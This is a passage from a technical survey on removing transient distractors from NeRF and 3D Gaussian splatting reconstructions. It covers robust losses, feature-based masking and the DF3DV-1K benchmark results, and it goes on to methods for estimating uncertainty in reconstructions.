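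A smooth surface can still contain errors caused by noise. On a set of mechanical parts with strong noise, the method produced the smoothest meshes of the five methods that Wang and colleagues compared, but its F1 score was the lowest, at 0.724. The other four, all trained on clean shapes, scored between 0.801 and 0.898. Wang and colleagues warn that such a method can produce misleadingly clean shapes, especially in fields such as medicine, and advise users to check the results against independent measurements.

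## Distractors: objects that change between photographs

If someone walks through a room while a photographer captures it, the photographs are inconsistent with one another even when each one is sharp and every camera pose is exact. *RobustNeRF* (Sabour, Vora and colleagues, 2023) defines a distractor as anything that does not persist throughout the capture session. Its examples include a pet, a child and the photographer's shadow. By this definition, a parked car is part of the scene but becomes a distractor if it drives away during the capture.

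### Minutes, months and video

Lu, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *DF3DV-1K*, distinguish three settings in which scenes change, although some methods work in more than one.

| Setting | Input | What changes | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual capture | Photographs from one camera over a short time | People, vehicles, moved objects, shadows | The static scene without them |
| Photo collection | Photographs from many cameras over months or years | All of these, plus weather, season, lighting and camera settings | The static scene under a chosen lighting |
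| Video of a moving scene | A dense sequence of frames | Objects move from frame to frame | The scene at each moment, with its moving objects |

Most work on distractors aims to recover a static scene from photographs. In video, however, the moving objects are usually what the user wants to see, so the model takes time as an extra input. *Reconstruct What You Can* (2026) applies distractor removal to 4D Gaussian splatting, a version of 3DGS for moving scenes.

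### How a passer-by becomes a floater

Suppose a wall has brightness 0.9, and a passer-by in a dark coat of brightness 0.1 hides one spot on it in two photographs. In m other photographs, the camera looks through the place where the passer-by stood and sees the wall. If the model puts a dark cloud of opacity α in that place, all these rays have a rendered brightness of 0.9 − 0.8α. The total squared error is

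$$2 \times 0.64\,(1-\alpha)^2 + m \times 0.64\,\alpha^2,$$

which is smallest at α = 2/(2 + m). With 18 clear views, the best opacity is 0.1, a faint haze that darkens the wall to 0.82. With three clear views it is 0.4, an obvious grey cloud, and with none it is 1, a solid floater. However many clear views there are, the squared error always leaves some of the passer-by in the scene.

With absolute error, the total is instead 0.8 × (2(1 − α) + mα). This is a straight line in α, so the best opacity is the one that fits the majority of photographs, which is 0 if m is more than two and 1 if m is less than two. But when Sabour and colleagues replaced squared error with absolute error in a NeRF method, PSNR rose by less than 1 dB on three of their four test scenes and by 3.2 dB on the other.

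Having a majority of photographs without the passer-by does not guarantee a clean reconstruction, because colour can depend on viewing direction. The cloud can look dark to the two cameras that photographed the passer-by and as bright as the wall to all the others, so the error is zero both in the photographs with the passer-by and in those without. The model can also leave the air empty and make the wall itself look dark from those two directions, which produces a smear in new views from nearby. Sabour and colleagues saw the clearest clouds when a distractor had stayed in place for several photographs, presumably because the views from several cameras were then consistent with a single position.

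Buschmann, Dogaru and colleagues (2023) point out in *RANRAC* that density depends only on position, so density that fits one inconsistent photograph also causes ghosting and smearing in views from other directions.

### Masks for known objects

If the distractors belong to known classes, a segmentation network can outline them and training can ignore those pixels. Similarly, *IDDR-NGP* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a detector to draw boxes around snowflakes, petals, leaves and confetti, then fits Instant-NGP to the pixels outside the boxes. Such methods fail on distractors outside the known classes, and Sabour and colleagues note that they leave shadows behind. They can also remove objects that stay still, because a mask for cars covers parked ones too.

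Selecting the distractors by hand needs no list. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NeRF On-the-go*, tried this by marking every distractor in every photograph with the Segment Anything Model. The resulting NeRF scored 20.2 dB on a mountain scene where the distractors were easy to outline, the same as their automatic method. On a fountain scene it scored 13.7 dB, against 20.1 dB for the automatic method. Selecting by hand was slow and still had trouble with thin structures, shadows and reflections.

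### NeRF-W: separate parts for lighting and passing objects

Martin-Brualla, Radwan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF in the Wild*, reconstructed landmarks from tourists' photographs on the internet. Their method, NeRF-W, gives each photograph two codes, short lists of numbers that training adjusts together with the network:

- The appearance code has 48 numbers and enters only the part of the network that outputs colour. It can make the whole scene darker or yellower for one photograph, but it cannot change the shape.
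- The transient code has 16 numbers and enters an additional branch of the network. For that photograph only, this branch outputs a second density and colour at each point, together with an uncertainty.

The program renders both parts together, so a transient tourist can hide the static building:

$$\hat{C}_i = \sum_k T_k\left(\alpha_k\,\mathbf{c}_k + \alpha_k^{\text{tr}}\,\mathbf{c}_k^{\text{tr}}\right)$$

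Transmittance T depends on both densities. The loss for a pixel is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert C_i - \hat{C}_i\rVert^2}{2\beta^2} + \log\beta + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^{\text{tr}}$$

where β is the pixel's rendered uncertainty and K is the number of samples on the ray. A large β makes the colour error count less, and the log β term stops β from growing everywhere. For a fixed error e, the first two terms are smallest when β = e. A pixel that is off by 0.8 therefore counts about 700 times less than one at the method's minimum uncertainty of 0.03, since (0.8/0.03)² ≈ 711. The last term penalises transient density. Without it, the transient branch could reproduce entire photographs and leave the static scene empty.

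The program leaves out the transient branch and the uncertainty when it renders a new view. On six landmarks, NeRF-W averaged 25.4 dB and the original NeRF 17.2 dB. Nearly all of the gain came from the appearance codes, since a version with only these codes reached 24.8 dB. A version with only the transient branch scored 14.9 dB, worse than NeRF. The scoring favoured models with appearance codes, because Martin-Brualla and colleagues fitted a code to the left half of each test photograph before scoring the right half, and models without codes could not adapt to the lighting in this way. The test is therefore stronger evidence about lighting than about passers-by. NeRF-W's depth maps looked much cleaner than NeRF's, but there were no measurements of the landmarks' shapes to check them against.

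Sabour and colleagues object that the balance between static and transient content is hard to tune. Ren and colleagues add that NeRF-W's uncertainty starts from random codes and does not use the photograph's content.

### RobustNeRF: a trimmed loss

Sabour and colleagues do not model the distractors at all. Their method, RobustNeRF, ignores pixels that the current model fits badly. At each training step it takes the residual ε of every pixel, the size of its colour error, and keeps the pixel if the residual is no larger than the median:

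$$w(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \varepsilon(r) \le \text{median}(\varepsilon) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The following grid shows invented residuals for 30 neighbouring pixels. Columns A to D show a wall, and columns E and F show a passer-by. The pixel at C3 shows the head of a nail, which the model has not learned yet.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
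| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | **0.30** | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Fifteen residuals are 0.03 or less and fifteen are 0.05 or more, so the median is 0.04. Trimming at the median discards all ten pixels of the passer-by, but also four ordinary wall pixels and the nail. If training never uses the nail's pixels, the model never learns to render the nail, and the nail's residual stays high. The median rule discards about half the pixels even when the photographs contain no distractors.

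Two further tests restore fine detail, based on the assumption that distractors usually cover large connected areas. The smoothing test keeps a pixel if at least half of the 3 × 3 block around it passed the median test. Seven of the nine pixels in the block around C3 passed, so the nail is restored. Only two passed in the block around E3, on the edge of the passer-by, so that pixel stays out. The wall pixel at D4 also stays out because it is next to the passer-by and only four pixels in its block passed.

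Smoothing does not restore a cable three pixels wide whose residuals are all high. For a pixel in the middle of the cable, none of the nine pixels passed, and for one at its edge only three did. The patch test therefore uses a larger area, keeping a whole 8 × 8 patch if at least 60% of the surrounding 16 × 16 block passed the smoothing test. A vertical cable of this width covers 48 of the 256 pixels in that block, so if the wall around it passed, about 81% of the block did, and the test keeps the cable. It would also keep a bird that covers 6 × 6 pixels, for the same reason. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that very small distractors may need a different patch size.

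Training uses a pixel if it passes any of the three tests, and repeats the tests as the model improves. The next table gives the PSNR, in decibels, of Mip-NeRF 360 trained with different losses. The last column shows Mip-NeRF 360 trained on photographs without distractors.

| Scene | Squared error | Absolute error | RobustNeRF | Clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statue | 19.1 | 19.6 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
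| Android | 19.4 | 19.4 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Crab | 25.7 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| BabyYoda | 23.0 | 26.2 | 30.9 | 32.6 |

On Crab, median trimming alone scored 18.2 dB, well below the score with ordinary squared error, because it discarded too much texture. Smoothing raised the score to 30.0 dB and patches to 30.8 dB. With patches, training reached 30 dB in 70,000 steps instead of 250,000, though with clean photographs it took only 25,000.

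The trimmed loss can still discard real parts of the scene. Ren and colleagues found that it missed shoes and carpet that few photographs showed, and parts of a bicycle in a scene with no distractors. On their mountain scene, where distractors covered little of the photographs, RobustNeRF scored 17.5 dB and plain Mip-NeRF 360 scored 19.6 dB.

RANRAC, a method by Buschmann and colleagues, rejects whole photographs before fitting its final model. It fits a rough NeRF to a small random set of photographs, renders the remaining views and measures how well they match the actual photographs. After many attempts, it keeps the set that gave the best match and fits the final model to the data consistent with it. If 60% of the photographs are free of distractors, a random set of ten is entirely clean about 0.6% of the time, so a 99% chance of finding one takes about 760 attempts. Buschmann and colleagues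 therefore accept sets that are only cleaner than average.

### Recognising distractors by what they look like

A grey coat in front of a grey wall produces only a small colour error, so residuals alone cannot identify it as a distractor. Image features can help. A feature is a list of numbers from a pretrained network that describes what a patch of an image shows. Two pedestrians therefore have similar features even in different clothes.

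NeRF On-the-go uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, in four steps:

1. DINOv2 computes a feature for every pixel of every photograph.
2. A small network turns each feature into an uncertainty β.
3. The NeRF trains on the squared colour error divided by 2β², so uncertain pixels count less.
4. The small network trains separately, on a measure that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of rendered and photographed patches.

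The measure in step 4 can reveal the grey coat because its folds differ in structure from the wall. An additional term encourages pixels with similar features to have similar uncertainty, even in different photographs. If a pushchair clearly differs from the model in one photograph, the network can therefore give it less weight in another where its colour matches the background.

The full method scored 21.4 dB on a patio scene with heavy occlusion. It scored 17.1 dB with squared colour error in step 4, and 16.7 dB when the NeRF and the small network shared one loss. The next table averages the PSNR that Ren and colleagues reported for two scenes at each level of occlusion. In the whole dataset, distractors cover between 5% and more than 30% of the images.

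| NeRF method | Low occlusion | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| NeRF-W | 17.6 | 18.9 | 14.7 |
| RobustNeRF | 16.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| NeRF On-the-go | 20.1 | 22.5 | 22.4 |

Ren and colleagues report that their method still predicts wrong uncertainties for windows, metal and other surfaces whose appearance changes strongly with viewing direction.

Researchers soon used image features with 3DGS as well. *SpotlessSplats* (2024) takes them from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. One version groups similar pixels into clusters and accepts or rejects each cluster as a whole. Another trains a small network alongside the 3DGS model. This version is slightly slower but separates objects more precisely. *WildGaussians* (2024) combines DINO features with a model of changing appearance, so it also works on photo collections.

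*SpotlessSplats* may fail to separate a distractor from a nearby static object of the same kind, such as a moving chair beside a stationary one, because the features it uses describe what an object is, not whether it changed between photographs.

### Delaying new ellipsoids and training two models

A passer-by in a few photographs can cause the same large position gradients as missing detail, so ordinary 3DGS adds ellipsoids there. According to *RobustSplat++* (2025), the added ellipsoids then fit the passer-by and changes in lighting. Like the earlier *RobustSplat* (2025), it delays adding ellipsoids until training has fitted the static structure. With fewer ellipsoids at the start, the model is less able to reproduce something that appears in only a few photographs.

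*Robust Neural Rendering in the Wild with Asymmetric Dual 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) introduces AsymGS, which uses two 3DGS models. Models trained differently are less likely to contain the same floaters, so a disagreement between them can point to an error. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are correct, because both are trained on the same photographs and could both include a distractor that appears in many of them.

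### DF3DV-1K

The earlier test sets were small. RobustNeRF's has five scenes, and NeRF On-the-go's has twelve, only six of which have clean photographs for scoring. Lu and colleagues collected 1,048 scenes, 726 indoors and 322 outdoors, with 89,924 photographs from 12 consumer cameras. The scenes contain 128 types of distractor, and every scene has both clean and cluttered photographs. A subset of 41 scenes, DF3DV-41, covers 17 scenarios, most of them designed to be difficult.

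They trained plain 3DGS and nine distractor-free methods on the cluttered photographs and compared the renderings with the clean photographs. The nine were the four 3DGS methods above, two versions of T-3DGS, DeSplat, DeGauss and OCSplats. All the methods used the same settings for every scene. The table gives PSNR in decibels, plus LPIPS on the full dataset.

| Method | RobustNeRF data | On-the-go data | DF3DV-1K | DF3DV-41 | LPIPS, DF3DV-1K |
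|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 3DGS | 25.44 | 19.33 | 17.93 | 18.10 | 0.330 |
| T-3DGS-TMR | 26.79 | 19.82 | 18.11 | 18.41 | 0.296 |
| WildGaussians | 27.25 | 22.60 | 18.78 | 19.26 | 0.293 |
| T-3DGS | 28.46 | 22.80 | 18.92 | 19.00 | 0.263 |
| DeSplat | 28.57 | 22.74 | 19.26 | 19.31 | 0.249 |
| SpotlessSplats | 28.70 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 19.37 | 0.263 |
| DeGauss | 29.22 | 23.57 | 20.00 | 19.98 | 0.243 |
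| OCSplats | 28.91 | 22.98 | 20.02 | 19.84 | 0.247 |
| RobustSplat | 29.19 | 23.09 | 20.13 | 19.95 | 0.226 |
| AsymGS | 29.44 | 23.16 | 20.49 | 20.35 | 0.229 |

AsymGS has the highest PSNR on DF3DV-1K, with a squared error about 45% lower than that of plain 3DGS. But its PSNR on these thousand varied scenes is 9 dB lower than on the five tabletop scenes of the RobustNeRF data, which corresponds to nearly eight times the squared error.

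Distractors may not account for the whole drop. The cameras in DF3DV-1K normally set their exposure automatically, so brightness could vary between photographs, and some scenes would be difficult to reconstruct even without distractors. The gain over plain 3DGS is a better measure of what a method achieves. AsymGS gains 4.0 dB on the RobustNeRF data and 2.6 dB on DF3DV-1K.

Real captures may also be harder than this benchmark. Lu and colleagues made the poses more reliable by estimating them from the cluttered and clean photographs together, and they discarded scenes that they could not reconstruct even after adjusting COLMAP's settings. They scored only images, so the table does not show which methods placed the static surfaces most accurately.

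### Similar objects, splashes and darkness

Lu and colleagues identify three especially hard cases in DF3DV-41. The table compares them with everyday scenes.

| Scenario | Plain 3DGS | Largest gain | Gain of AsymGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors similar in kind to static objects | 16.2 dB | +1.0 dB (AsymGS) | +1.0 dB |
| Fluids | 14.5 dB | +1.7 dB (AsymGS) | +1.7 dB |
| Night | 20.3 dB | +1.5 dB (RobustSplat) | +1.4 dB |
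| Everyday scenes | 17.7 dB | +3.9 dB (RobustSplat) | +3.7 dB |

In a chess scene, some pieces move between photographs and others stay where they are. All the pieces have similar features, so methods that rely on features have difficulty removing only the ones that move. Several of these methods left parts of the moving pieces in the reconstruction.

Fluids break the assumption that a distractor is one connected, opaque object. The spray from washing a car, for example, is made of scattered, half-transparent drops. A mask that covers all the spray also removes much of the car, while a tighter mask leaves drops that blend into the car's surface.

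At night, a pedestrian and the wall behind them may both be nearly black, so the fixed thresholds that many methods tune on daytime photographs no longer separate the two. Errors between dark pixels are also numerically small, which makes the PSNR of plain 3DGS misleadingly higher at night than its average over DF3DV-41. Its LPIPS at night is 0.428, worse than its average of 0.331.

Shiny static objects were less of a problem than one might expect from RobustNeRF's results. On the reflective parts of 18 scenes, plain 3DGS scored 21.4 dB and AsymGS 23.2 dB, and none of the nine methods scored below plain 3DGS. Removing distractors helped these regions more than mistaken masks harmed them.

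### Repairing the renderings

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a diffusion model could correct the remaining errors. They applied DIFIX, the repair network from *Difix3D+*, to renderings from all ten methods. DIFIX normally receives a clean photograph as a reference, but a cluttered capture may not contain one, so they supplied another rendering instead. The averages below cover the On-the-go data and DF3DV-41.

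| Repair | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.82 | 0.211 |
| DIFIX as released | 20.16 | 0.223 |
| DIFIX fine-tuned on the RobustNeRF data | 20.54 | 0.203 |
| DIFIX fine-tuned on 1,007 scenes of DF3DV-1K | 21.78 | 0.154 |

As released, DIFIX made the average image worse. It had been trained to repair reconstructions made from too few photographs, and it often left distractors in place or altered static objects. After fine-tuning on pairs of damaged renderings and clean photographs from DF3DV-1K, it improved the average image by almost 1 dB. Increasing the number of fine-tuning scenes from 250 to 750 raised the result from 21.42 dB to 21.69 dB.

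Repair improved the best reconstructions least. It added 1.8 dB to plain 3DGS but only 0.4 dB to AsymGS, and repaired plain 3DGS still scored lower than unrepaired AsymGS. If several views clearly show the same distractor, the fine-tuned network may keep it as part of the scene.

### Removing distractors in a single pass

All the reconstruction methods above fit each scene separately. A feed-forward model does not, so it has to recognise distractors using what it learned from other scenes. *Distractor-free Generalizable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2024) was the first method to do this for 3DGS, according to Lu and colleagues. *Wild3R* (2026) builds on the feed-forward model AnySplat. Its training images contain random lighting changes and transient objects, but the training target is a scene without those objects.

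Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Geometry Transformer in the Wild*, remove distractors from point clouds instead of radiance fields. Their method, VGTW, modifies either VGGT or a similar network called π³. Both networks use attention, which lets each image patch draw information from patches in other photographs. The network gives each pair of patches a score s, and the weights are

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

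Suppose a patch of wall has scores of 2 and 1 with two other patches of the same wall, and a score of 2 with a passer-by. The passer-by gets 42% of the weight. If the program sets the passer-by's score to minus infinity, its weight becomes zero and the two wall patches get 73% and 27%. Pan and colleagues did this with known masks and found that false points lost their high confidence and the point clouds became cleaner.

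Users do not have such masks, so Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the network to work without them. One loss makes the features of distractors less similar to features in other photographs, and another makes matching static features more similar. An extra output predicts a distractor mask, which removes any remaining distractor points. Training needed photographs with masks but no 3D measurements.

VGTW was tested on six On-the-go scenes that were not in its training data, with ten randomly chosen photographs from each. Accuracy error is the Chamfer distance from the prediction to the reference, and completeness error is the Chamfer distance from the reference to the prediction.

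| Network | Accuracy error | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 0.041 | 0.146 |
| VGTW built on VGGT | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| π³ | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| VGTW built on π³ | 0.027 | 0.060 |

Both versions improved on average, but on the heavily occluded patio scene the version built on VGGT had a slightly higher completeness error than VGGT itself. An older network, DUSt3R, still estimated depth better at low and high occlusion. Pan and colleagues produced the reference points by running π³ on clean photographs rather than by measuring the scenes, so the scores for π³ and the version built on it leave out errors that π³ makes even without distractors. Their other test used the RobustNeRF scenes, whose photographs also supplied training data, so it is weak evidence of performance in new places.

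### A person who stands still and a car that leaves

A guard who stands motionless in a lobby during the whole capture is not a distractor by Sabour and colleagues' definition. The guard's position in the lobby is the same in every photograph, so the residuals are small and a trimmed loss correctly keeps the guard. A mask for people would remove the guard, and a network that has learned to associate people with distractors might do the same. A record of the lobby at that moment should include the guard, but a map for use next week should not, and nothing in the photographs indicates that the guard will leave.

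Suppose a parked car leaves halfway through a capture of 40 photographs, all of which show its parking space. The car is a distractor by definition, but it is present in 20 of the photographs and absent from the other 20. By the earlier calculation, minimizing squared error makes the car half-transparent, with an opacity of 20/(20 + 20) = 0.5. With absolute error, every opacity between 0 and 1 gives the same total error.

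Training with a trimmed loss can produce a scene with or without the car. If the model fits the car slightly better early in training, the photographs of the empty space have larger residuals. Training then ignores more of them, and the car becomes clearer. If the car had stayed for 30 of the 40 photographs, the method would probably keep it and treat the empty space as the distractor, because the loss favours whatever most photographs show. By definition, the car would still be the distractor, since it was not there throughout.

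A method that uses the order of the photographs can resolve this, since the latest ones show the space empty. Methods for unordered photographs lack this information. The closest scenario in DF3DV-41 is probably what Lu and colleagues call semi-transient distractors, and the results there vary widely. OCSplats scored 2.5 dB higher than plain 3DGS, while DeGauss scored 0.6 dB lower and SpotlessSplats 0.3 dB lower.

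### A clean map and a moving robot

A robot that returns to a building next month is better off with a map that leaves out last month's visitors. If the map kept a passer-by as a floater, the robot might detour around empty space or treat a clear corridor as blocked. A corridor that is empty in the map may still have somebody in it when the robot arrives, so the robot has to detect people with its live sensors and give those readings priority over the map.

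Removal also discards information that the robot could use. NeRF-W leaves out its transient branch when it renders, so a crossing where pedestrians appeared in half the photographs looks the same as one where none appeared. A separate record of where distractors appeared would let the robot slow down at the busy crossing without treating the photographed pedestrians as solid obstacles.

Removing a permanent object is the more dangerous mistake. A floater may delay the robot, but if training discards a thin railing as an outlier, the map shows a clear path where there is a barrier. Live sensors may detect the railing, though a thin or shiny one can be hard for them to detect too. Its absence would barely change the image scores.

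## Estimating where a reconstruction is wrong

A robot can be careful around a missing railing or an invented wall if its map marks the region as doubtful. Plain NeRF and 3DGS models contain no such marks, so researchers have developed many ways to calculate an uncertainty for each pixel or point. They use the word for four different quantities:

- Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data, such as noise or changing light.
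- Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing evidence, such as surfaces that no camera saw.
- A predicted error is an estimate of how far a rendered colour or depth is from the true one, whatever the cause.
- A bound with stated coverage is a limit that the true error stays within in a stated share of cases, such as 90%.

Suppose a hundred photographs of a room show a screen that flickers between brightness 0.2 and 0.8, but a pillar hides one corner of the room from every camera.

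| Quantity | Flickering screen | Unseen corner |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric uncertainty | High, however many photographs there are | No data to estimate it from |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Low, because the average brightness is clearly 0.5 | High, until someone takes a photograph from behind the pillar |
| Predicted error | 0.3, since every new photograph differs from 0.5 by that much | Should be large, though a lucky guess could have the right colour |
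| 90% bound on error | 0.3 is enough | Can fail everywhere in the corner and still hold for 90% of the room's pixels |

Duan and Wong (2026), in *Evidential Neural Radiance Fields*, separate the first two quantities with a standard formula. If a colour c has a mean μ and a variance σ² that are themselves uncertain, then

$$\text{Var}[c] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}[\mu]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

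Suppose three models fit the photographs equally well. For the screen, they give means of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, each with a variance of 0.09. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.09, and the epistemic part is less than 0.0001. For the corner, they might give means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with tiny variances, which makes the epistemic part 0.107.

In *Sources of Uncertainty in 3D Scene Reconstruction*, Klasson, Mereu and colleagues (2024) distinguish noise, missing views, moving objects and wrong camera poses as sources of uncertainty in real scenes, and warn that these sources interact. A model can treat noise as detail it has not yet learned, and a passer-by adds variation while also hiding part of the scene.

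### Ranking errors and getting their size right

Two scores are common in this research. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the true colour is under the predicted distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{(c-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better, and values can be negative. If a colour is off by 0.1, the NLL is lowest at σ = 0.1, where it is −0.88. It rises to −0.23 at σ = 0.3 and to 46.3 at σ = 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The NLL also improves when the colours become more accurate.

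The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) measures how closely the ranking of pixels by uncertainty matches their ranking by true error. The evaluation removes pixels step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average error of those that remain. It then repeats this, starting with the pixels that have the largest errors. AUSE is the area between the two curves, so a perfect ranking scores zero.

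A method can rank pixels perfectly by error and still give uncertainties of the wrong size. Suppose four pixels have errors of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a method gives them standard deviations of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The two sparsification curves are identical, so AUSE is zero, but every standard deviation is ten times too small and the average NLL is about 47. Uncertainties are calibrated when they match the actual errors, for instance when 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Klasson and colleagues measure calibration with the area under the calibration error (AUCE), which compares stated and actual coverage at many levels.

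In *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, Chu, Pan and Shi (2026) compared two sets of 3DGS uncertainties that had identical AUSE in each view. After calibration, one set narrowed the error intervals by 12.2 percentage points more than the other.

AUSE also depends on whether the errors are in colour or depth. A method can rank one well and the other badly.

### Learned variance

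The simplest method adds an output to the network, a variance βᵢ for the colour at each point, and trains it by minimising the NLL. ActiveNeRF, from 2022, renders the variance of a pixel with the squares of the usual weights:

$$\text{Var}[C] = \sum_i w_i^2\,\beta_i$$

This works for the flickering screen, where the model cannot reproduce both brightness levels and a large variance lowers the loss. In the unseen corner, neither the colour nor the variance is trained, so the network can output a small variance. When Klasson and colleagues trained such a NeRF on one side of a scene and rendered the other, it assigned most of its uncertainty to parts it could reconstruct and little to the unseen regions.

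The weights are squared because the method treats the points along a ray as independent, which Duan and Wong acknowledge is a simplification. Squaring can give fog a lower variance than a wall. A ray whose weight all falls in one segment, as at a wall, has that segment's full variance β, while a ray whose weight is spread evenly across ten segments, each with variance β, as in fog, has a variance of 10 × 0.1² × β = 0.1β. The 3DGS version that Klasson and colleagues tested uses unsquared weights and does not have this problem.

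### Ensembles and empty space

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Where the photographs don't fully determine the scene, the models may reconstruct it differently, so the variance of their renderings indicates epistemic uncertainty. For the flickering screen, all the models learn a brightness near 0.5, so the ensemble has almost no variance despite an error of 0.3.

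The members of an ensemble can also agree where there is no evidence. Sünderhauf, Abou-Chakra and Miller (2022), in *Density-aware NeRF Ensembles*, rendered a stretch of floor that no training photograph showed. Every member had almost no density along those rays and rendered the floor black, so the colour variance was negligible although the error was large.

Sünderhauf and colleagues used this to detect unobserved space. The weights along a ray add up to q, the chance that the ray stops anywhere. They average q over the ensemble and add a second term to the average colour variance:

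$$\psi^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{RGB}} + (1 - \bar{q})^2$$

The new term is close to 1 on the unseen floor, where q̄ is close to 0, and close to 0 on a solid surface. It cannot detect an invented surface, because if the models fill the corner behind the pillar with an opaque wall, q̄ is 1 there too. It can also mark a ray into open sky as uncertain when the model correctly places nothing there.

The tests used Instant-NGP models on eight real scenes, with 4 to 12 training photographs each. With ten models, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) was −0.47 using both the density term and the colour variance, 1.55 using only the density term, and 739 using only the colour variance. The medians were −1.02, −0.88 and −1.23, so colour variance alone did best on a typical pixel but very badly on a few. Using five models instead of ten gave an average of −0.35, which is nearly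 as good. Each model took about 26 seconds to train.

### How far a model can move without changing its images

*Bayes' Rays* needs only one trained NeRF. Goli, Reading and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes' Rays*, ask how far each region of the scene could shift without making the training images worse. They lay a grid of 256 points a side over the scene, and each point can push the space around it in any direction. For each displacement θₖ, the program calculates how much the colours of R sampled rays would change, and from this a variance:

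$$\sigma_k^2 \approx \left(\frac{2}{R}\sum_r \left\lVert \frac{\partial C(r)}{\partial \theta_k}\right\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\right)^{-1}$$

The small constant λ keeps the result finite. The method is a Laplace approximation, which models plausible solutions as a normal distribution centered on the trained one and uses the curvature of the loss to set its width.

In the middle of a blank white wall, shifting the surface changes no pixel, so the derivatives are zero and the variance is at its maximum. The variance is also at its maximum behind the pillar, because no training ray depends on the shift. At the edge of a dark nail head, a small shift changes several pixels, so the variance is small. Few other methods directly reveal the ambiguity of a white wall.

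The calculation takes about 90 seconds and uses the trained model and the camera poses, but not the photographs. Goli and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of ten NeRFs on eight scenes and found that the two methods ranked depth errors about equally well. Four of the scenes came from the Light Field (LF) dataset. *WarpRF* (Safadoust, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) later found that dataset's reference depths to be highly inaccurate. The other four scenes had depths supplied with the ScanNet dataset. Hiding every region above an uncertainty threshold also removed floaters, with image quality similar to that of a diffusion-based method that takes 20 minutes.

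Goli and colleagues note that their method doesn't capture aleatoric uncertainty, so it can miss the uncertainty caused by a flickering screen. Its estimates are also local, so the variance for a fence with repeating slats can be small even though shifting the fence by a whole slat might fit the images just as well. The size of the estimates depends on an assumed noise level, so the method is better for ranking parts of a scene by uncertainty than for stating an error in centimetres.

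Jiang, Lei and Daniilidis (2024), in *FisherRF*, apply a similar calculation to the model's own parameters, such as the positions and colours of 3DGS ellipsoids. Fisher information measures how strongly the rendered images depend on each parameter. As *Uncertainty-driven 3D Gaussian Splatting Active Mapping via Anisotropic Visibility Field* (2026) explains, FisherRF treats all parameters as independent. The value of a new camera pose p then reduces to a sum:

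$$\text{gain}(p) \approx \sum_k \frac{H_k(p)}{H_k(\text{train})}$$

H_k(train) is the information that the existing photographs contain about parameter k, and H_k(p) is what the new one would add. Adding 50 units to a parameter that already has 100 contributes 0.5 to the sum, while adding 5 units to a parameter that has 1 contributes 5, so the criterion favours views of poorly constrained parts. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2024) points out that the sum needs no photograph from the new pose, because it depends only on how the renderings change with the parameters. But if structure from motion found no points behind the pillar, a 3DGS model may have no ellipsoids there, in which case the sum has no terms for that region.

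FisherRF has predicted colour errors poorly. In *QuantileGS*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the true errors of 3DGS renderings on three datasets (−0.06, −0.05 and −0.07). Sensitivity to the parameters shows where the model could change, which is not necessarily where its colours are wrong. FisherRF did better on depth. In tests by Safadoust and colleagues, its AUSE for depth errors was 0.355 on one dataset and 0.295 on another, compared with 0.510 and 0.522 for Manifold, another 3DGS method.

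### Evidential NeRF

Duan and Wong wanted both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a single NeRF and a single rendering pass. In their method, Evidential NeRF, the network outputs an aleatoric and an epistemic variance for every point, besides the usual colour and density. The program renders both with squared weights, as in ActiveNeRF. A pixel's mean and variance then follow a distribution with four parameters:

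$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma, \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha, \beta)$$

Here γ is the predicted colour, and ν acts like the number of observations behind it, since an average of ν independent observations has a variance of σ²/ν. The two kinds of uncertainty are

$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}$$

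The photographs do not fully determine how the total uncertainty divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. With α = 2, the settings β = 0.06, ν = 1 and β = 0.09, ν = 3 predict the same distribution of colours, so they have the same likelihood. The first divides the uncertainty equally, and the second makes three quarters of it aleatoric. Duan and Wong resolve this by adding a term to the loss, |c − γ|(2ν + α), which penalises a large ν where the predicted colour is wrong, so the split depends partly on their choice of term.

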